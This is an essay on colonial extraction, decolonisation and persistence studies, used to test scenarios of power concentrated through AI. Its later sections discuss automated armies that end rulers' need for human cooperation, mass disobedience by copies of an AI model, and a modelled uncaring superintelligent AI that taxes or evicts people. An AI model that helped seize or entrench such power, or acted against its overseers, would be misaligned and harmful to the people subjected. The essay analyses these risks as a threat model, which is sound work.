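By 1789 Saint-Domingue's free people of colour were almost as numerous as its whites. They owned about a third of the colony's 480,000 slaves and made up most of the militia that controlled the slaves, according to *The Haitian Revolution (1791-1804)* (Popkin, 2014). The whites therefore needed the free people of colour but refused to treat them as equals. When revolution broke out in France that year, the planters demanded the right to govern themselves, the free people of colour demanded equal rights, and both groups lobbied Paris. In October 1790 Vincent Ogé, a free man of colour, led a small uprising without asking the slaves to join it, and white troops quickly crushed it.

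The slaves began their own revolt in August 1791, on the large plantations of the north. At first their leaders asked for much less than abolition. They wanted freedom for themselves and their families, and three days a week for the other slaves to work on their own account. The whites refused to concede anything because they expected France to send troops. This nearly worked, and by the autumn of 1792 French soldiers had retaken most of the colony.

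Then the rulers split. Revolutionaries in Paris had overthrown the king, and most whites in the colony refused to obey the new government's two commissioners, who supported equal rights for free people of colour. In June 1793 white forces tried to seize the main port. The commissioners had too few troops, so they promised freedom to any slaves who would fight for them. The commissioners' side won, and by October they had freed everyone in the colony. In February 1794 the French parliament abolished slavery in all French colonies.

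Many members of the French National Convention sincerely opposed slavery, but they also needed soldiers when they decreed its abolition in 1794. Britain and Spain had sent troops into Saint-Domingue, and France was likely to lose the colony unless black fighters supported it. Popkin points out that France never applied the decree in its two small slave colonies in the Indian Ocean, which Britain was not threatening.

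One black general, Toussaint Louverture, joined the French that spring and gradually became the colony's ruler. The British held several ports until 1798. Geggus (1979), in *Yellow Fever in the 1790s*, calculates that about 12,700 of the 20,200 soldiers they sent died, with disease causing around 95 percent of the deaths. McNeill (1999), in *Ecology, Epidemics and Empires*, puts British deaths at about 50,000, but Geggus's figure is probably more accurate because he worked mainly from army returns. Most people who had grown up in West Africa or the Caribbean were immune to yellow fever, the main cause of death, while the British crowded thousands of new arrivals into port towns full of mosquitoes.

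Napoleon tried to retake control of Saint-Domingue in 1802 with an expedition that used two-thirds of the French navy, according to the historian Philippe Girard. Toussaint and his generals surrendered within months, and the French deported him. BnF's *The 1802 Expedition to Saint-Domingue (Haiti) and the Louisiana Purchase* explains that the expedition's commander, Charles Leclerc, did not officially restore slavery, because he feared losing the black troops who had changed sides. But many people in Saint-Domingue rebelled when they learned that France was restoring slavery in Guadeloupe.

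Jean-Jacques Dessalines, formerly Toussaint's leading general, then turned against the French again. He had predicted that they would "fall ill and die like flies". Leclerc's force lost almost 25,000 of its 35,000 men in nine months. When Britain and France went back to war in May 1803, the French troops could no longer get supplies or reinforcements. They surrendered by the end of the year, and Dessalines declared independence on 1 January 1804.

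Enslaved people in Saint-Domingue greatly outnumbered the whites for decades but could not free themselves. Popkin concludes that the whites' better weapons kept them in control until the French Revolution divided them. That division alone would not have freed anyone, since the French commissioners turned to the slaves only because thousands of them were already in arms. If the commissioners had commanded an army of machines, they would not have needed to promise freedom, and yellow fever would not have weakened that army as it did the European troops.

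The revolution did not end the demand for forced work either. Toussaint needed income from sugar and coffee to pay his army, so he sent most former slaves back to the plantations. He gave them wages and more free time but did not let them leave or farm land of their own. In 1801 he crushed a rebellion led by one of his closest followers, who wanted to divide the land more evenly.

### How Parliament took over the East India Company

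The East India Company lost power mostly to the British government. The Indian rebellion of 1857 ended its rule, but by then Parliament had been taking control of the company for more than 80 years.

| Year of act | What Parliament changed |
|---|---|
| 1773 | Ministers could see the Company's letters from India, and a governor-general and council named in the act took charge of Bengal |
| 1784 | A board of ministers could give orders on war, taxes and administration, while the directors kept the trade and most appointments |
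| 1813 | Other British merchants could trade with India |
| 1833 | The Company stopped trading and became purely a government |
| 1853 | Examinations replaced the directors' right to choose civil servants, and the Crown appointed a third of the directors |
| 1858 | The Crown took over the Company's territory and army |

Parliament got its first chance to regulate the Company because the Company ran out of money. By 1772 it had spent heavily on its army, its warehouses were full of unsold tea, and it owed the government £400,000 a year. Parliament lent it £1.4 million and imposed new rules. Many members also resented Company officials who came home rich and bought seats in the House of Commons, and the British public was learning of a famine in Bengal that had killed perhaps millions of people in 1769 and 1770. Even so, Warren Hastings, who governed Bengal, reported that the Company collected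 more land tax in 1771 than before the famine, partly by making survivors pay for neighbours who had died or fled.

Rivalry within the British elite shaped the later acts. In 1783 the politician Charles James Fox proposed to hand the Company to commissioners chosen by Parliament. Opponents feared that his party would gain control of the Company's well-paid jobs, and the king persuaded the House of Lords to reject the bill. William Pitt's act passed the next year because it left most of those jobs with the directors. Merchants from ports such as Liverpool and Glasgow campaigned for the act of 1813 because they wanted a share of the trade.

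Indians gained little from any of this. The act of 1784 condemned schemes of conquest in India, yet the Company conquered most of the country over the next 70 years, often with ministers' approval. After 1858, Indian taxpayers kept paying dividends to the Company's shareholders until 1874.

Parliament could control the East India Company, even though the Company's army became larger than Britain's own, because its directors and shareholders lived in London, it held its monopoly by law, and it relied on the Royal Navy. Its soldiers were also months away by sea. A government today has similar leverage over an AI company that needs its courts, permits and electricity grid. The government would lose much of that leverage if the company's systems also ran its ministries and army, so it would be wise to set its terms before then.

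### Independence after 1945

About 644 million people lived in colonies and similar territories in 1938. Today the United Nations counts about 2 million, in 17 territories. Jansen and Osterhammel date most of the change to the three decades after 1945. In 1960 alone, 18 countries joined the UN. After the Second World War, many colonial experts accepted that colonial rule in Asia would end, but almost all thought it would last in Africa.

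The Second World War had weakened the colonial powers. Japan had driven them out of most of Southeast Asia, and Britain owed India about £1.3 billion for wartime troops and supplies. In February 1946 up to 20,000 sailors of the Royal Indian Navy mutinied. The British could no longer be confident that Indian forces would hold the country for them, and they left in August 1947.

Africans put pressure on colonial governments through strikes and protests. Railway workers in French West Africa struck for more than five months in 1947 and 1948 to demand the same conditions as French staff. According to *Decolonizing Decolonization* (Cooper, 2025), most political leaders in French Africa did not originally want separate nations. Léopold Sédar Senghor of Senegal, for example, wanted an African federation that would join France as an equal. France had given Africans partial citizenship in 1946, and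 they used it to demand equal wages, schools and medical care.

Meeting those demands would have been extremely expensive. In the mid-1950s France began to transfer power to each territory, partly so that Africans would stop asking Paris for equality. French and African politicians then ended up with a kind of independence that, in Cooper's account, neither had sought until the late 1950s. African workers and voters didn't have to defeat the French army, because they could make the empire cost more than France wanted to pay. They could do this because France claimed to treat them as citizens.

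Pressure from the superpowers could undo a military victory. In December 1948, Dutch troops captured the Indonesian nationalists' capital and most of their leaders. The United States then threatened to cut off aid that the Netherlands needed to recover from the Second World War, and the Dutch recognised Indonesia's independence a year later. France brutally suppressed a major uprising in Madagascar between 1947 and 1949, but the island still became independent in 1960.

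France's withdrawal from Algeria is the best example of a coloniser leaving a war it was winning. The National Liberation Front began its revolt in 1954. Algeria had about a million European settlers and some nine million Muslims, and most French politicians considered it part of France. By 1956 France had around 400,000 soldiers there. They broke the rebels' network in Algiers, built an electric fence along the Tunisian border, and forced about two million villagers into camps. By 1960 they had badly weakened the rebel forces inside the country, and far more Algerians were fighting for France than against it.

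France was still spending heavily on the war and sending hundreds of thousands of young conscripts to serve in Algeria. Reports that the army was torturing prisoners damaged its reputation at home and abroad. In December 1960, huge crowds of Algerians demonstrated for independence. The next month, 75 percent of voters approved President Charles de Gaulle's policy of self-determination. At a press conference in April 1961, he said that Algeria cost France more than it brought in.

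Later that month, four retired generals seized Algiers to keep Algeria French. De Gaulle ordered soldiers not to obey them. Many conscripts heard him on transistor radios and refused to help the generals. The coup collapsed within days. Algeria became independent in July 1962, after about 25,000 French soldiers and several hundred thousand Algerians had died.

If AI-controlled robots had done the fighting, French families would not have had to send their sons, and voters might have tolerated the war for much longer. If those robots had obeyed the generals, France might also have lost its elected government. In Portugal, junior officers tired of colonial wars overthrew the dictatorship in April 1974, and nearly all of the country's African territories were independent by the end of 1975.

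Historians disagree about whether to credit the end of colonial rule to liberation movements, the superpowers or European governments that wanted to limit their losses. Cooper thinks several separate developments happened to overlap. The Algerian case supports his view, because France left to escape a burden that existed only because Algerians kept resisting.

### Population growth and the price of ruling

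*Population Increase and the End of Colonialism* (Grossman and Iyigun, 1997) offers an economic explanation for why European powers gave up all their large colonies in Africa and Southeast Asia between 1946 and 1976. In the model, people in a colony divide their time between productive work and subversion. As the population grows, each person has more to gain from subversion, until the colony becomes a net burden on the home country.

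An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose 100 people work on colonial estates, produce 2,000 a year and receive half of it as wages. Someone who spends the year stealing from the owners can expect to get 0.8 percent of the owners' profit. Then the population doubles but the amount of land stays the same, so output grows by only about 40 percent.

| | 100 people | 200 people |
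|---|---|---|
| Output | 2,000 | 2,830 |
| Wage per worker | 10 | 7 |
| Owners' profit before paying guards | 1,000 | 1,410 |
| Expected gain from a year of stealing | 8 | 11 |

When the population grows from 100 to 200, theft becomes more profitable than work, because wages have fallen and there is more to steal. The owners then have to pay for guards. If guards cost more than 410, the owners earn less than they did before the population grew. Above 1,410, the colony loses money.

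The model helps explain why people might resist without trusting millions of others to join them, since each person who steals or sabotages gains something directly. It is less convincing for strikers and guerrillas, because they often risked far more than they could hope to gain personally.

Kenya fits the model fairly well. Its population grew from about 5.4 million in 1948 to 8.6 million in 1962, while European settlers held much of the best farmland. The Mau Mau revolt of the 1950s drew heavily on people with little or no land, and Britain spent about £55 million suppressing it. But Gabon, with only about half a million people in a territory larger than Britain, became independent in 1960, the same year as crowded Nigeria. Population growth cannot explain why such different colonies became independent together. The Second World War, pressure from the superpowers and the example of other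 new states probably explain the timing better.

A rival model, *Decolonization* (2008), gives more weight to trade and chance. In the model, the coloniser takes part of the colony's wealth, and the cost of a successful revolution varies unpredictably. When that cost is low, the coloniser has to concede independence. Its account fits the sudden changes after 1945 better than slow population growth does, although a model with an unpredictable cost can fit almost any date.

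AI would have two opposing effects on Grossman and Iyigun's calculation. People without jobs would lose no wages by turning to subversion, so more of them might try it. But if machines could guard the owners' property for almost nothing, a larger population would no longer make a colony too expensive to hold.

### Which causes AI would change

The table sorts the main causes of collapse by how much each depended on the cooperation of the ruled. The last column assumes that AI can do most of the work of soldiers, police and officials.

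| Cause | Example | Did it depend on the ruled? | Likely effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revolt | Saint-Domingue, 1791 | Yes | Weaken |
| Strike | French West African railways, 1947–48 | Yes | Weaken |
| Mutiny | Royal Indian Navy, 1946 | Yes | Weaken, if the AI obeys |
| Fiscal cost | Algeria, 1954–62 | Partly | Weaken |
| Home-country politics | Congo Free State, 1908 | Mostly not | Leave, as long as voters keep their influence |
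| Rival power | Japan's empire, 1945 | No | Leave, unless one state gets far ahead |
| Split in the elite | Whites in Saint-Domingue, 1790s | No | Might strengthen |

Machines that do the work and the policing would reduce both strikes and fiscal cost. The effect on mutiny is harder to judge, because every copy of a widely used AI model could disobey at once.

Splits in the elite might become more common because AI also threatens well-educated people. Peter Turchin, who studies long-run patterns in history, argues in an essay on generative AI that popular anger does not bring down a government without "counter-elites", people with the skills and connections to lead who have broken with those in power. Many have been lawyers, including Robespierre, Lenin, Castro and Gandhi. The United States had 1.5 lawyers for every 1,000 people in 1970 and 4 by 2010, and Turchin cites an estimate that AI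 could automate 44 percent of legal work. He expects this to produce many ambitious, indebted graduates with nothing to lose.

Many colonial leaders fit this description. Toussaint, for example, had been free before the revolution and had owned a small plantation with a few slaves. But in mid-1802, after Toussaint and his generals had all submitted to the French, many former slaves kept fighting and kept the revolt alive. They might not have won if Dessalines had not come back with trained troops. Turchin is probably right about what it takes to win but too dismissive of what ordinary people can do on their own.

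Dismissed lawyers and officials would be most dangerous to a ruler while he still needed human police and soldiers, because they could persuade some of those forces to change sides. Once machines had replaced the police, the lawyers and officials might lead large crowds and still be unable to threaten him. Splits among the few people who controlled the machines could still bring the regime down. Those people would have more to fight over than any colonial faction did, because the winner might never have to share power again.

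### How long an AI-backed regime could last

Many extractive systems lasted for centuries, so the fact that nearly every colony has ended does not show that extraction always defeats itself. The system that drafted men to the mines at Potosí in 1600 continued until 1812. Portugal held Luanda, on the coast of Angola, for most of the four centuries before 1975. The end of an empire also did not usually mean freedom. Jansen and Osterhammel observe that until the twentieth century, people took it for granted that a new empire would replace one that fell.

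MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could make a regime last far longer than colonial regimes did. A regime that had automated its army and administration could save a loyal AI model and keep replacing its workforce with new copies. They add that a country briefly ahead in AI could turn its lead into "permanent dominance" by seizing minerals, energy sites or even resources in space.

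In one simple example of how a lead could grow, two economies follow the same path of ever-faster growth, but one starts a year ahead. After a year the leader is about 20 times as large as the other, and after two years about 150 times. The example depends on growth continuing to speed up, which no economy has sustained for long at anything like this pace. But if it happened even for a few years, the country behind might never be able to threaten the one in front.

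AI's effect on how long a regime lasts would depend on which causes of collapse it removed. Suppose a regime has a 1 percent chance of falling each year, so that it lasts 100 years on average. If strikes, revolts and mutinies account for 0.7 percentage points of that risk and AI removes them completely, the average rises to about 333 years. The regime would still not be permanent, and to last much longer it would also have to reduce the risks from foreign rivals and from divisions among its own leaders.

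Japan lost its colonial empire in 1945 after the United States defeated it. A world government would have no foreign rivals to defeat it, and MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that its constitution could therefore last for an extremely long time.

Divisions among leaders would be harder to remove. Perfect copies of an AI model could keep following the same orders, but those orders would eventually become outdated, and opponents would have unlimited time to find weaknesses in a model that never changed. So somebody would need the authority to change the model, and that person would sooner or later die or lose the trust of the others. Colonial governments had the same problem on a smaller scale. The whites of Saint-Domingue, the richest colony in the world, were fighting each other over who should run it when they lost control.

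## How long the effects of extraction lasted

Some effects of colonial extraction have outlasted the regimes that practised it. Villages just inside the Congo's old rubber concessions were still poorer a century later than villages just outside them. If that is typical, people who hold concentrated power for a short time could shape a society long after they lose it.

To test whether the effects of extraction have lasted, economists use persistence studies, which compare places once under an extractive institution with similar places that were not. Similar places are hard to find. Rulers had reasons for mining, planting or settling where they did, so a difference between two regions today may come from whatever attracted the rulers rather than from the institution.

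### Peru's forced mine labour

Dell (2010), in *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita*, compared similar communities just inside and just outside the area that had to send men to the mines. Spanish officials set the area's boundary mainly by distance from the mines and by altitude, because they believed only highland people could survive hard work above 4,000 metres.

Along much of the boundary the mountains drop steeply, so people on either side would have lived differently even without the draft. Dell therefore used only a stretch in southern Peru where altitude and language are much the same on both sides. She also checked whether one side had been richer before the draft began. In the early 1570s Spanish inspectors assessed how much tribute each district could afford, and their assessments hardly differed across the boundary.

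Dell used a regression discontinuity, which allows for gradual changes across a region and measures only the sudden jump at the boundary. Gradual changes matter because if living standards fell by 1 percent with every kilometre east, two villages 20 kilometres apart would differ by nearly a fifth even if the draft had never existed. Dell estimated the jump in three ways, and the table gives the results for districts within 50 kilometres of the boundary. The ranges, calculated from her margins of error, should contain the true figure about 95 percent of the time.

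| How Dell allowed for location | Household consumption inside the draft area, 2001 | Likely range | Extra stunting among children, 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latitude and longitude | 28% lower | 53% lower to 10% higher | 9 points |
| Distance to Potosí | 28% lower | 40% to 13% lower | 8 points |
| Distance to the boundary | 20% lower | 33% to 4% lower | 6 points |

Dell estimates that the labor draft lowered consumption by about 25 percent and raised stunting by about 6 percentage points, in a region where 40 percent of children were stunted (far too short for their age). The stunting result is firmer because it comes from about 100,000 schoolchildren, while the consumption survey reached only about a quarter of the districts. The estimates from her most flexible method are also consistent with the draft having no effect on consumption.

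### Land and roads

Dell's explanation of how a draft that ended in 1812 could still affect households in 2001 starts with landowners. Large estates, called haciendas, competed with the mines for workers, so Spanish officials restricted them inside the draft area and protected the villages' communal land instead. By 1689 a typical district there had one hacienda, about 11 fewer than Dell estimates it would have had without the draft.

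After independence, Peru no longer needed men for the mines. In 1821 it abolished communal landholding without giving peasants titles they could enforce. Aspiring landowners then went to court to claim fields they said were abandoned, or frightened peasants into signing bills of sale. Parts of the old draft area suffered rebellions and cattle rustling well into the twentieth century. Outside the draft area, landowners had held their estates securely since the 1600s, and they used their political connections to get roads built.

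The government broke up the haciendas in the 1970s, but the roads remained. Districts in the old draft area have about 20 metres of regional road per square kilometre, and Dell's estimates imply that they would have more than twice as much without the draft. Farmers there are also less likely to sell any of their crops. In 2004 more than 10,000 people demonstrated in Ilave, a town in the old draft area, and some of them lynched the mayor, whom they accused of failing to pave the access road and build a market.

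It is surprising that large landowners helped in Peru, because they seem to have done the opposite in India. Richens cites research by Abhijit Banerjee and Lakshmi Iyer which found that Indian farming is less productive today where the British collected land revenue through large landlords. The difference may lie in what people would have had without landlords. Many Indian farmers elsewhere dealt with the government directly and had some claim to their own fields, while Peruvian villagers without a landlord were exposed to the labor draft, and later to anyone who wanted their land.

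Migration may explain part of the gap too. In 1689, 52 percent of people in a sample of exempt districts had ancestors the Spanish had assigned to live elsewhere, compared with 35 percent inside the draft area. Carpio and Guerrero (2016), in *Migration as a channel of persistence*, find that the old draft districts now have 47 percent fewer surnames, which also suggests that people left or avoided them. If the strongest or most skilled people were the most likely to flee, their descendants could be richer today for that reason. Dell shows that recent migration cannot account for her results, but she had too little data to rule out an effect of colonial migration.

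### Settler mortality and national income

Dell compared villages within one country. *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, by Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, compares former colonies to try to explain why some are much richer than others. Countries with secure property rights are richer on average, but this could be because rich countries can afford good courts. To test whether institutions affect income, the three economists needed something that had affected a colony's institutions long ago and had no other effect on its income now.

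To estimate how much institutions affect incomes today, Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson used the rate at which Europeans in each colony had died of disease. Where the death rate was low, Europeans settled in large numbers and wanted protection for their own property. Where it was high, few stayed, and the colonisers set up extractive institutions that later governments inherited. Local adults had more immunity to these diseases, so the three economists argued that the old death rates should not affect incomes today except through institutions. In an early version of the paper (2000), they attributed about three-quarters of the income differences among former colonies to institutions.

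*Institutions, Technology and Prosperity* (Acemoglu, 2025) repeats the exercise with recent data. A former colony where Europeans died at twice the rate they did in another now scores about 0.28 points lower on the World Bank's rule-of-law index, where most of these countries fall between −2 and 2. Its income per head is about a third lower. If disease affected income only through institutions, these gaps imply that one more point on the index makes a country about 4.5 times as rich.

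The ordinary correlation between the index and income implies only a 2.5-fold difference in income. The larger figure could be right if the index is a crude measure of institutions, because measurement error weakens correlations. It could also be too large if places that were deadly to Europeans are poor for reasons other than their institutions. By Acemoglu's figures, settler mortality accounts for 41 percent of the variation in the rule of law among former colonies, so other factors must account for more than half.

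### The dispute over the death rates

In a comment on *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, Albouy (2012) checked the sources for the paper's death rates. Only 28 of the 64 countries had a rate from within their own borders. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson had given the other 36 rates from places they thought had similar diseases.

Some of these choices are hard to defend. The figures for Mali, Niger, Burkina Faso, Cameroon, Gabon, Angola and Uganda came from three French military campaigns in western Mali. Mali's figure was 2,940 deaths a year per 1,000 soldiers, calculated by multiplying by six the 49 percent of one expedition that yellow fever had killed in two months. The figures for 16 Latin American countries came from the deaths of 19 bishops, scaled up to match the death rate of French soldiers fighting in Mexico. The figure for Hong Kong was the death rate of a British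 force near Beijing, 1,200 miles away. Soldiers stationed in Hong Kong in the 1840s had died at 19 times that rate.

Albouy also objected to mixing death rates for soldiers in barracks with rates for soldiers on campaign, who died of disease more often because they had worse food, water and shelter. The data used barracks rates for the United States and Canada but campaign rates for many poorer countries. This would make poor countries look deadlier than they were and the evidence for the theory look stronger. When Albouy dropped the borrowed figures and accounted for which rates came from campaigns, the link between settler deaths and property rights fell by about two-fifths and was no longer statistically significant. Adding controls such as latitude weakened it further.

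Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2011), in *Hither Thou Shalt Come, But No Further*, replied that Albouy had discarded almost 60 percent of their sample even though doctors and life insurers of the time had left plenty of evidence about the countries he dropped. They said he had coded campaigns inconsistently, and that his results for the smaller sample depended heavily on Gambia. They agreed that some of the highest death rates were unreliable, and proposed counting every rate above 250 per 1,000 as 250. With that cap, they reported, their results largely held even in Albouy's 28 countries.

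The cap is reasonable as a description of settlers' behaviour, since expecting a quarter of the settlers to die each year would probably be enough to keep a family at home. But Albouy points out that the cap removes much of the variation within Africa and puts more weight on comparisons like that between the United States and Argentina, whose mortality figure comes from the bishops. Auer (2007) tried to avoid relying on the records by predicting settler deaths from a geographic model of disease, but this makes it harder to rule out a direct effect of geography on income.

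The 2024 Nobel prize revived the argument, which remains unsettled. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, passed on a colleague's complaints in a blog post, *Controversy over recently honored claims* (2024), including that the data could support almost any theory. Gelman had not examined the case himself. Acemoglu's update uses new figures for income and the rule of law but keeps the death rates published in 2001. It does not apply the cap on those rates that he and his co-authors had called superior.

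Better data on settler death rates would not answer Albouy's other main objection, which is that settlers in places like Canada and New Zealand "imported their entire civilization". They brought schooling, skills and trading connections as well as property law, so death rates can't be used to tell which of these made the difference. It is still very plausible that colonial rule affected later institutions, but the claim that anyone has measured how much those institutions are worth is much weaker.

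### Sugar factories on Java

Extraction did not always leave a place poorer than its neighbours. In *The Development Effects of the Extractive Colonial Economy* (2017), Dell and Olken studied the sugar districts of Java's Cultivation System. Cane spoils soon after cutting, so the Dutch built factories close to the fields. Dell and Olken compared the land around these factories with nearby sites that would have suited a factory equally well. In *Colonial policies can result in economic growth* (2019), an announcement of the published study, Dell said that places near the old factories are now more industrialised, with more infrastructure and richer, better-educated residents.

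The Java study also compared villages on either side of the boundary of each factory's supply area. Those that had to grow cane own more communal land and have more schools today. In Peru, men had to leave home to work in the mines for months at a time, sometimes 1,000 kilometres away, and the mines left little behind in their villages. On Java, the work and the factories were close to where people lived, and other businesses could use the same roads and suppliers after the Dutch had gone.

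These results compare two sets of places that were both under Dutch rule, so they don't show that the Javanese gained from it. They also leave out the harm the system did to people at the time. De Zwart and colleagues found that death rates rose where the government demanded more labour.

### Administrators and growth in Africa

Richens also compared the number of European administrators per African in the late 1930s with economic growth from independence to 1992. Colonies with more administrators per African grew faster after independence, especially where few people had lived under centralised states before colonial rule. A simple theory of extraction would not predict this result. The table gives his average annual growth rates per head, in percent, for 17 countries at the extremes.

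| European administrators relative to population | Mostly centralised before colonial rule | Mostly decentralised |
|---|---|---|
| Many | 1.39 | 1.50 |
| Few | 0.54 | −0.02 |

Taken literally, his estimates imply that Sierra Leone would have grown one percentage point faster each year if Britain had administered it as closely as France administered neighbouring Guinea. By 1992 that would have made its people more than a third richer.

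Richens attributes the difference in growth to the disputes over custom that came with relying on chiefs, not to any benefit from European officials in themselves. The disputes made a farmer's right to land depend on whom the farmer knew. Markus Goldstein and Christopher Udry found that land rights still depend on connections in part of Ghana, where farmers without political connections are more likely to lose a field while it lies fallow. These farmers therefore leave their land fallow for too short a time, and it yields less.

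The pattern is suggestive, but Richens had data on only about 30 countries, and some of the groups in the table contain just three. Colonies with more revenue could afford more officials, and although he allowed for this, other differences may remain. The period also matters, since Ghana, which had few administrators for its population, has grown much faster since the 1990s than Gabon, which had many. Closely administered colonies could also be extractive. In the same analysis, colonies grew more slowly after independence if foreigners had taken a larger share of their income as profits.

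### Criticisms of persistence studies

Neighbouring places tend to be alike in soil, climate, language and wealth. If 100 districts fall into five regions, and the districts within each region are much alike, they provide little more information than five districts would. A chance match between two maps can then look like overwhelming evidence. In 2020 the economist Morgan Kelly applied basic checks for this problem to 25 persistence studies from leading journals. The estimated effects typically fell by more than half, and most of the well-known results were no longer statistically significant.

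The settler mortality study has a version of this problem, because its 64 countries share only 36 different death rates. Dell's design is less vulnerable to it, because she looks for a jump at a boundary and allows for gradual change on either side. But her margins of error for living standards account for similarity within districts but not between neighbouring ones, so they may be somewhat too narrow.

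Historians also object to what Austin called the compression of history, in which a study connects 1700 directly to 2000 and leaves out everything people did in between. Dell answers this objection better than most because she has figures on haciendas from 1689, 1845 and 1940. Her evidence also shows that the measured effect can depend heavily on the year. In 1876 only 3.6 percent of people in the region could read, and the rate was about two percentage points lower inside the draft area. By 2001 there was little sign of a gap in schooling. In 1989, when Shining Path's Maoist guerrillas urged people to spoil their ballots, the share of blank and spoiled votes was about 11 percentage points higher inside the former draft area. By 2002 that difference had disappeared.

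These studies can also overstate how much Europeans determined what happened. Richens argues that Acemoglu and his co-authors exaggerate how freely colonisers could impose the institutions they wanted, and he cites the historian Christopher Bayly for a similar argument about India. This fits what is known about chiefs, who bargained over their orders and often changed them. If African or Indian institutions survived under a colonial label, some of what the statistics measure as the legacy of colonial rule predates it.

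### What carries over to AI

Dell's evidence, the best of this group, supports the idea that early arrangements can outlast the people who made them. Spanish officials in Peru restricted haciendas to keep men available for the mines, and this determined who later had the influence to demand roads. No official intended farmers to lack roads in 2001. Acemoglu calls this kind of process path dependence, in which the original institution disappears but affects which changes come next. His example is Costa Rica and Guatemala, which Spain had governed as one territory. Both changed a great deal after independence, but Guatemala became far more repressive, partly because it had started with different farm sizes and a larger indigenous population.

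Acemoglu thinks colonisation, industrialisation and AI are all moments when small differences between institutions can grow into large ones. If he is right, decisions about who owns AI hardware, or who may inspect AI companies, could matter long after today's companies and governments have gone. It would be hard to tell in advance which decisions these will be, since the Dutch and the Spanish both forced people to work, but with opposite lasting effects on nearby villages.

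Lasting poverty doesn't show that colonizers kept their power. Spain lost Peru in the 1820s, and lower consumption in certain villages there in 2001 is not evidence of who governs them now. Persistence studies also measure income and health among people who are alive to answer a survey. They provide much less evidence about societies that colonists destroyed, such as those of Tasmania, where too few people survived for this kind of comparison.

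The rulers in these studies all needed labour, too. Peru shows some of what can happen when one particular need for labour ends. The labour draft ended in 1812, and within ten years the new state had removed Spain's protection of communal land. People who wanted the land began to take it, though they usually still wanted the villagers to stay and work on it.

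## Four AI scenarios tested against the history

When Peru stopped needing villagers as miners, landowners still wanted them as farm workers. AI could end one such need or several at once. The table describes four scenarios and whom those in charge would still need in each.

| Scenario | Production | Administration | Force | Acceptance | Nearest colonial case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler or company whose AI does nearly all governing and fighting | Perhaps many workers, perhaps none | A few people who direct the AI | The same few | Close allies and foreign powers | East India Company, without its Indian soldiers |
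| A democracy that no longer needs its citizens' work | Hardly anyone | Politicians and some officials | Few people | A majority of voters | Black and Coloured voters in the Cape |
| Countries with advanced AI dealing with countries without it | Some miners and chip makers abroad | Local governments | Local police | Voters at home and rival powers | Hyderabad and Siam |
| AI replaces office work only | Most manual workers | Few clerks | Human soldiers and police | Much of the workforce | South Africa's gold mines |

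### One ruler with an automated state

The East India Company came closer than any other company to ruling a large country from a small office. Its London headquarters had as few as 35 staff for much of the eighteenth century, according to *How the world's most powerful company was dismantled*, an essay by the historian William Dalrymple that DT Next reprinted in 2026. By 1803 the company's army had about 200,000 men, twice as many as Britain's. An AI company with an automated army would not face the risk of mutiny that the East India Company faced from its mostly Indian soldiers.

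The Company also came to think of its power as its own. Swati Srivastava's *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (2022) draws on the records of 16,740 meetings of its managers and shareholders between 1678 and 1795. At first they treated their authority as a privilege granted by the Crown and Parliament, but after the conquest of Bengal they increasingly claimed it as a right. ProMarket quotes Robert Clive, who led that conquest, telling Parliament in 1769 that the Company were "sovereigns of a rich, populous, fruitful country".

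How much an automated ruler took from people would depend on what he wanted from them. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) models an AI that cares nothing for people and is too strong for them to punish. The reasoning also applies to a human ruler with obedient machines. If he seizes everything people have this year, worth S, they see little point in producing, and he gets only s in each later year. He can instead take a smaller amount, T, every year and leave them enough to keep working. If he values next year's income at a fraction δ of this year's, he does at least as well by taking T each year when δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

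With S = 100, T = 40 and s = 10, the ruler taxes people instead of looting them if δ is at least two-thirds. If δ is 0.95, taxing is worth 800 to him in total and looting is worth 290. A ruler who expects to be gone in a year or two would loot, much as the Congo's rubber companies did. Thompson expects a powerful AI to tax people instead, because it could expect to exist for a very long time.

This works only if people's labour produces the income. Suppose the ruler wants the land, and machines on it would earn him 60 a year once the inhabitants had gone. Then s is 60, and seizing everything is worth 1,240, against 800 from taxing people. Patience makes things worse for the inhabitants here, because a patient ruler gains most from owning the land. Thompson thinks people would keep some economic value, since an AI would have better uses for its time than, say, mining zinc. But if a machine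 could mine zinc for less than it costs to feed a miner, the ruler would have no reason to keep the miner.

Thompson also argues that people could refuse to produce more than they need to survive, which would force even a ruler with no long-term interest in them to pay in advance. The idea comes from research on bandits in precolonial Africa. Refusing would not have helped villagers in the Congo, because sentries held their families hostage.

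If a ruler with automated police and soldiers still wanted people's work, he would probably keep them alive and make it hard for them to leave. If he wanted only their land or electricity, he would probably evict them. It would count against this view if such a ruler left office after losing an election, or obeyed a court that ruled against him on something valuable, when nobody could have forced him to.

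Colonial rulers were foreigners. A ruler may feel more for his own people, but that doesn't always protect them. Officials in Australia hesitated to treat poor Europeans as harshly as they treated Aboriginal people. The Khmer Rouge, however, were Cambodians, and they murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979, according to *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Being foreign also made some colonial rulers easier to remove. Belgium's parliament could take the Congo from Leopold, and France could leave Algeria and still have a country of its own. A domestic dictator has nowhere to withdraw to, so he may fight harder to stay.

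80,000 Hours is also not very convinced by the hope that a completely secure ruler would have no rational reason to silence or torture his critics. Australia's history supports that doubt. Governments there were still taking Aboriginal children from their families in the 1960s, when Aboriginal people threatened nobody's rule. Officials, many of whom believed they were helping, took an estimated one in ten to one in three Aboriginal children between 1910 and 1970, according to a 1997 national inquiry.

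The AI might not obey the ruler, and 80,000 Hours suggests that fear of this could discourage people from using AI to seize power. But the East India Company kept relying on Indian soldiers for fifty years after a mutiny at Vellore in 1806, when Indian soldiers angry about new dress rules killed more than a hundred British troops. The Company could not have held or extended its territory without Indian soldiers. An ambitious ruler might likewise accept a serious risk of disobedience if he stood to gain enough from using AI.

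### A democracy that no longer needs its citizens' work

Most colonial subjects began without votes or any real standing in court, whereas citizens of democracies have both. This difference is a good reason to expect that citizens would be treated better after automation than colonial subjects were, and it makes most colonies weak evidence about what would happen. The Cape Colony in southern Africa is an exception.

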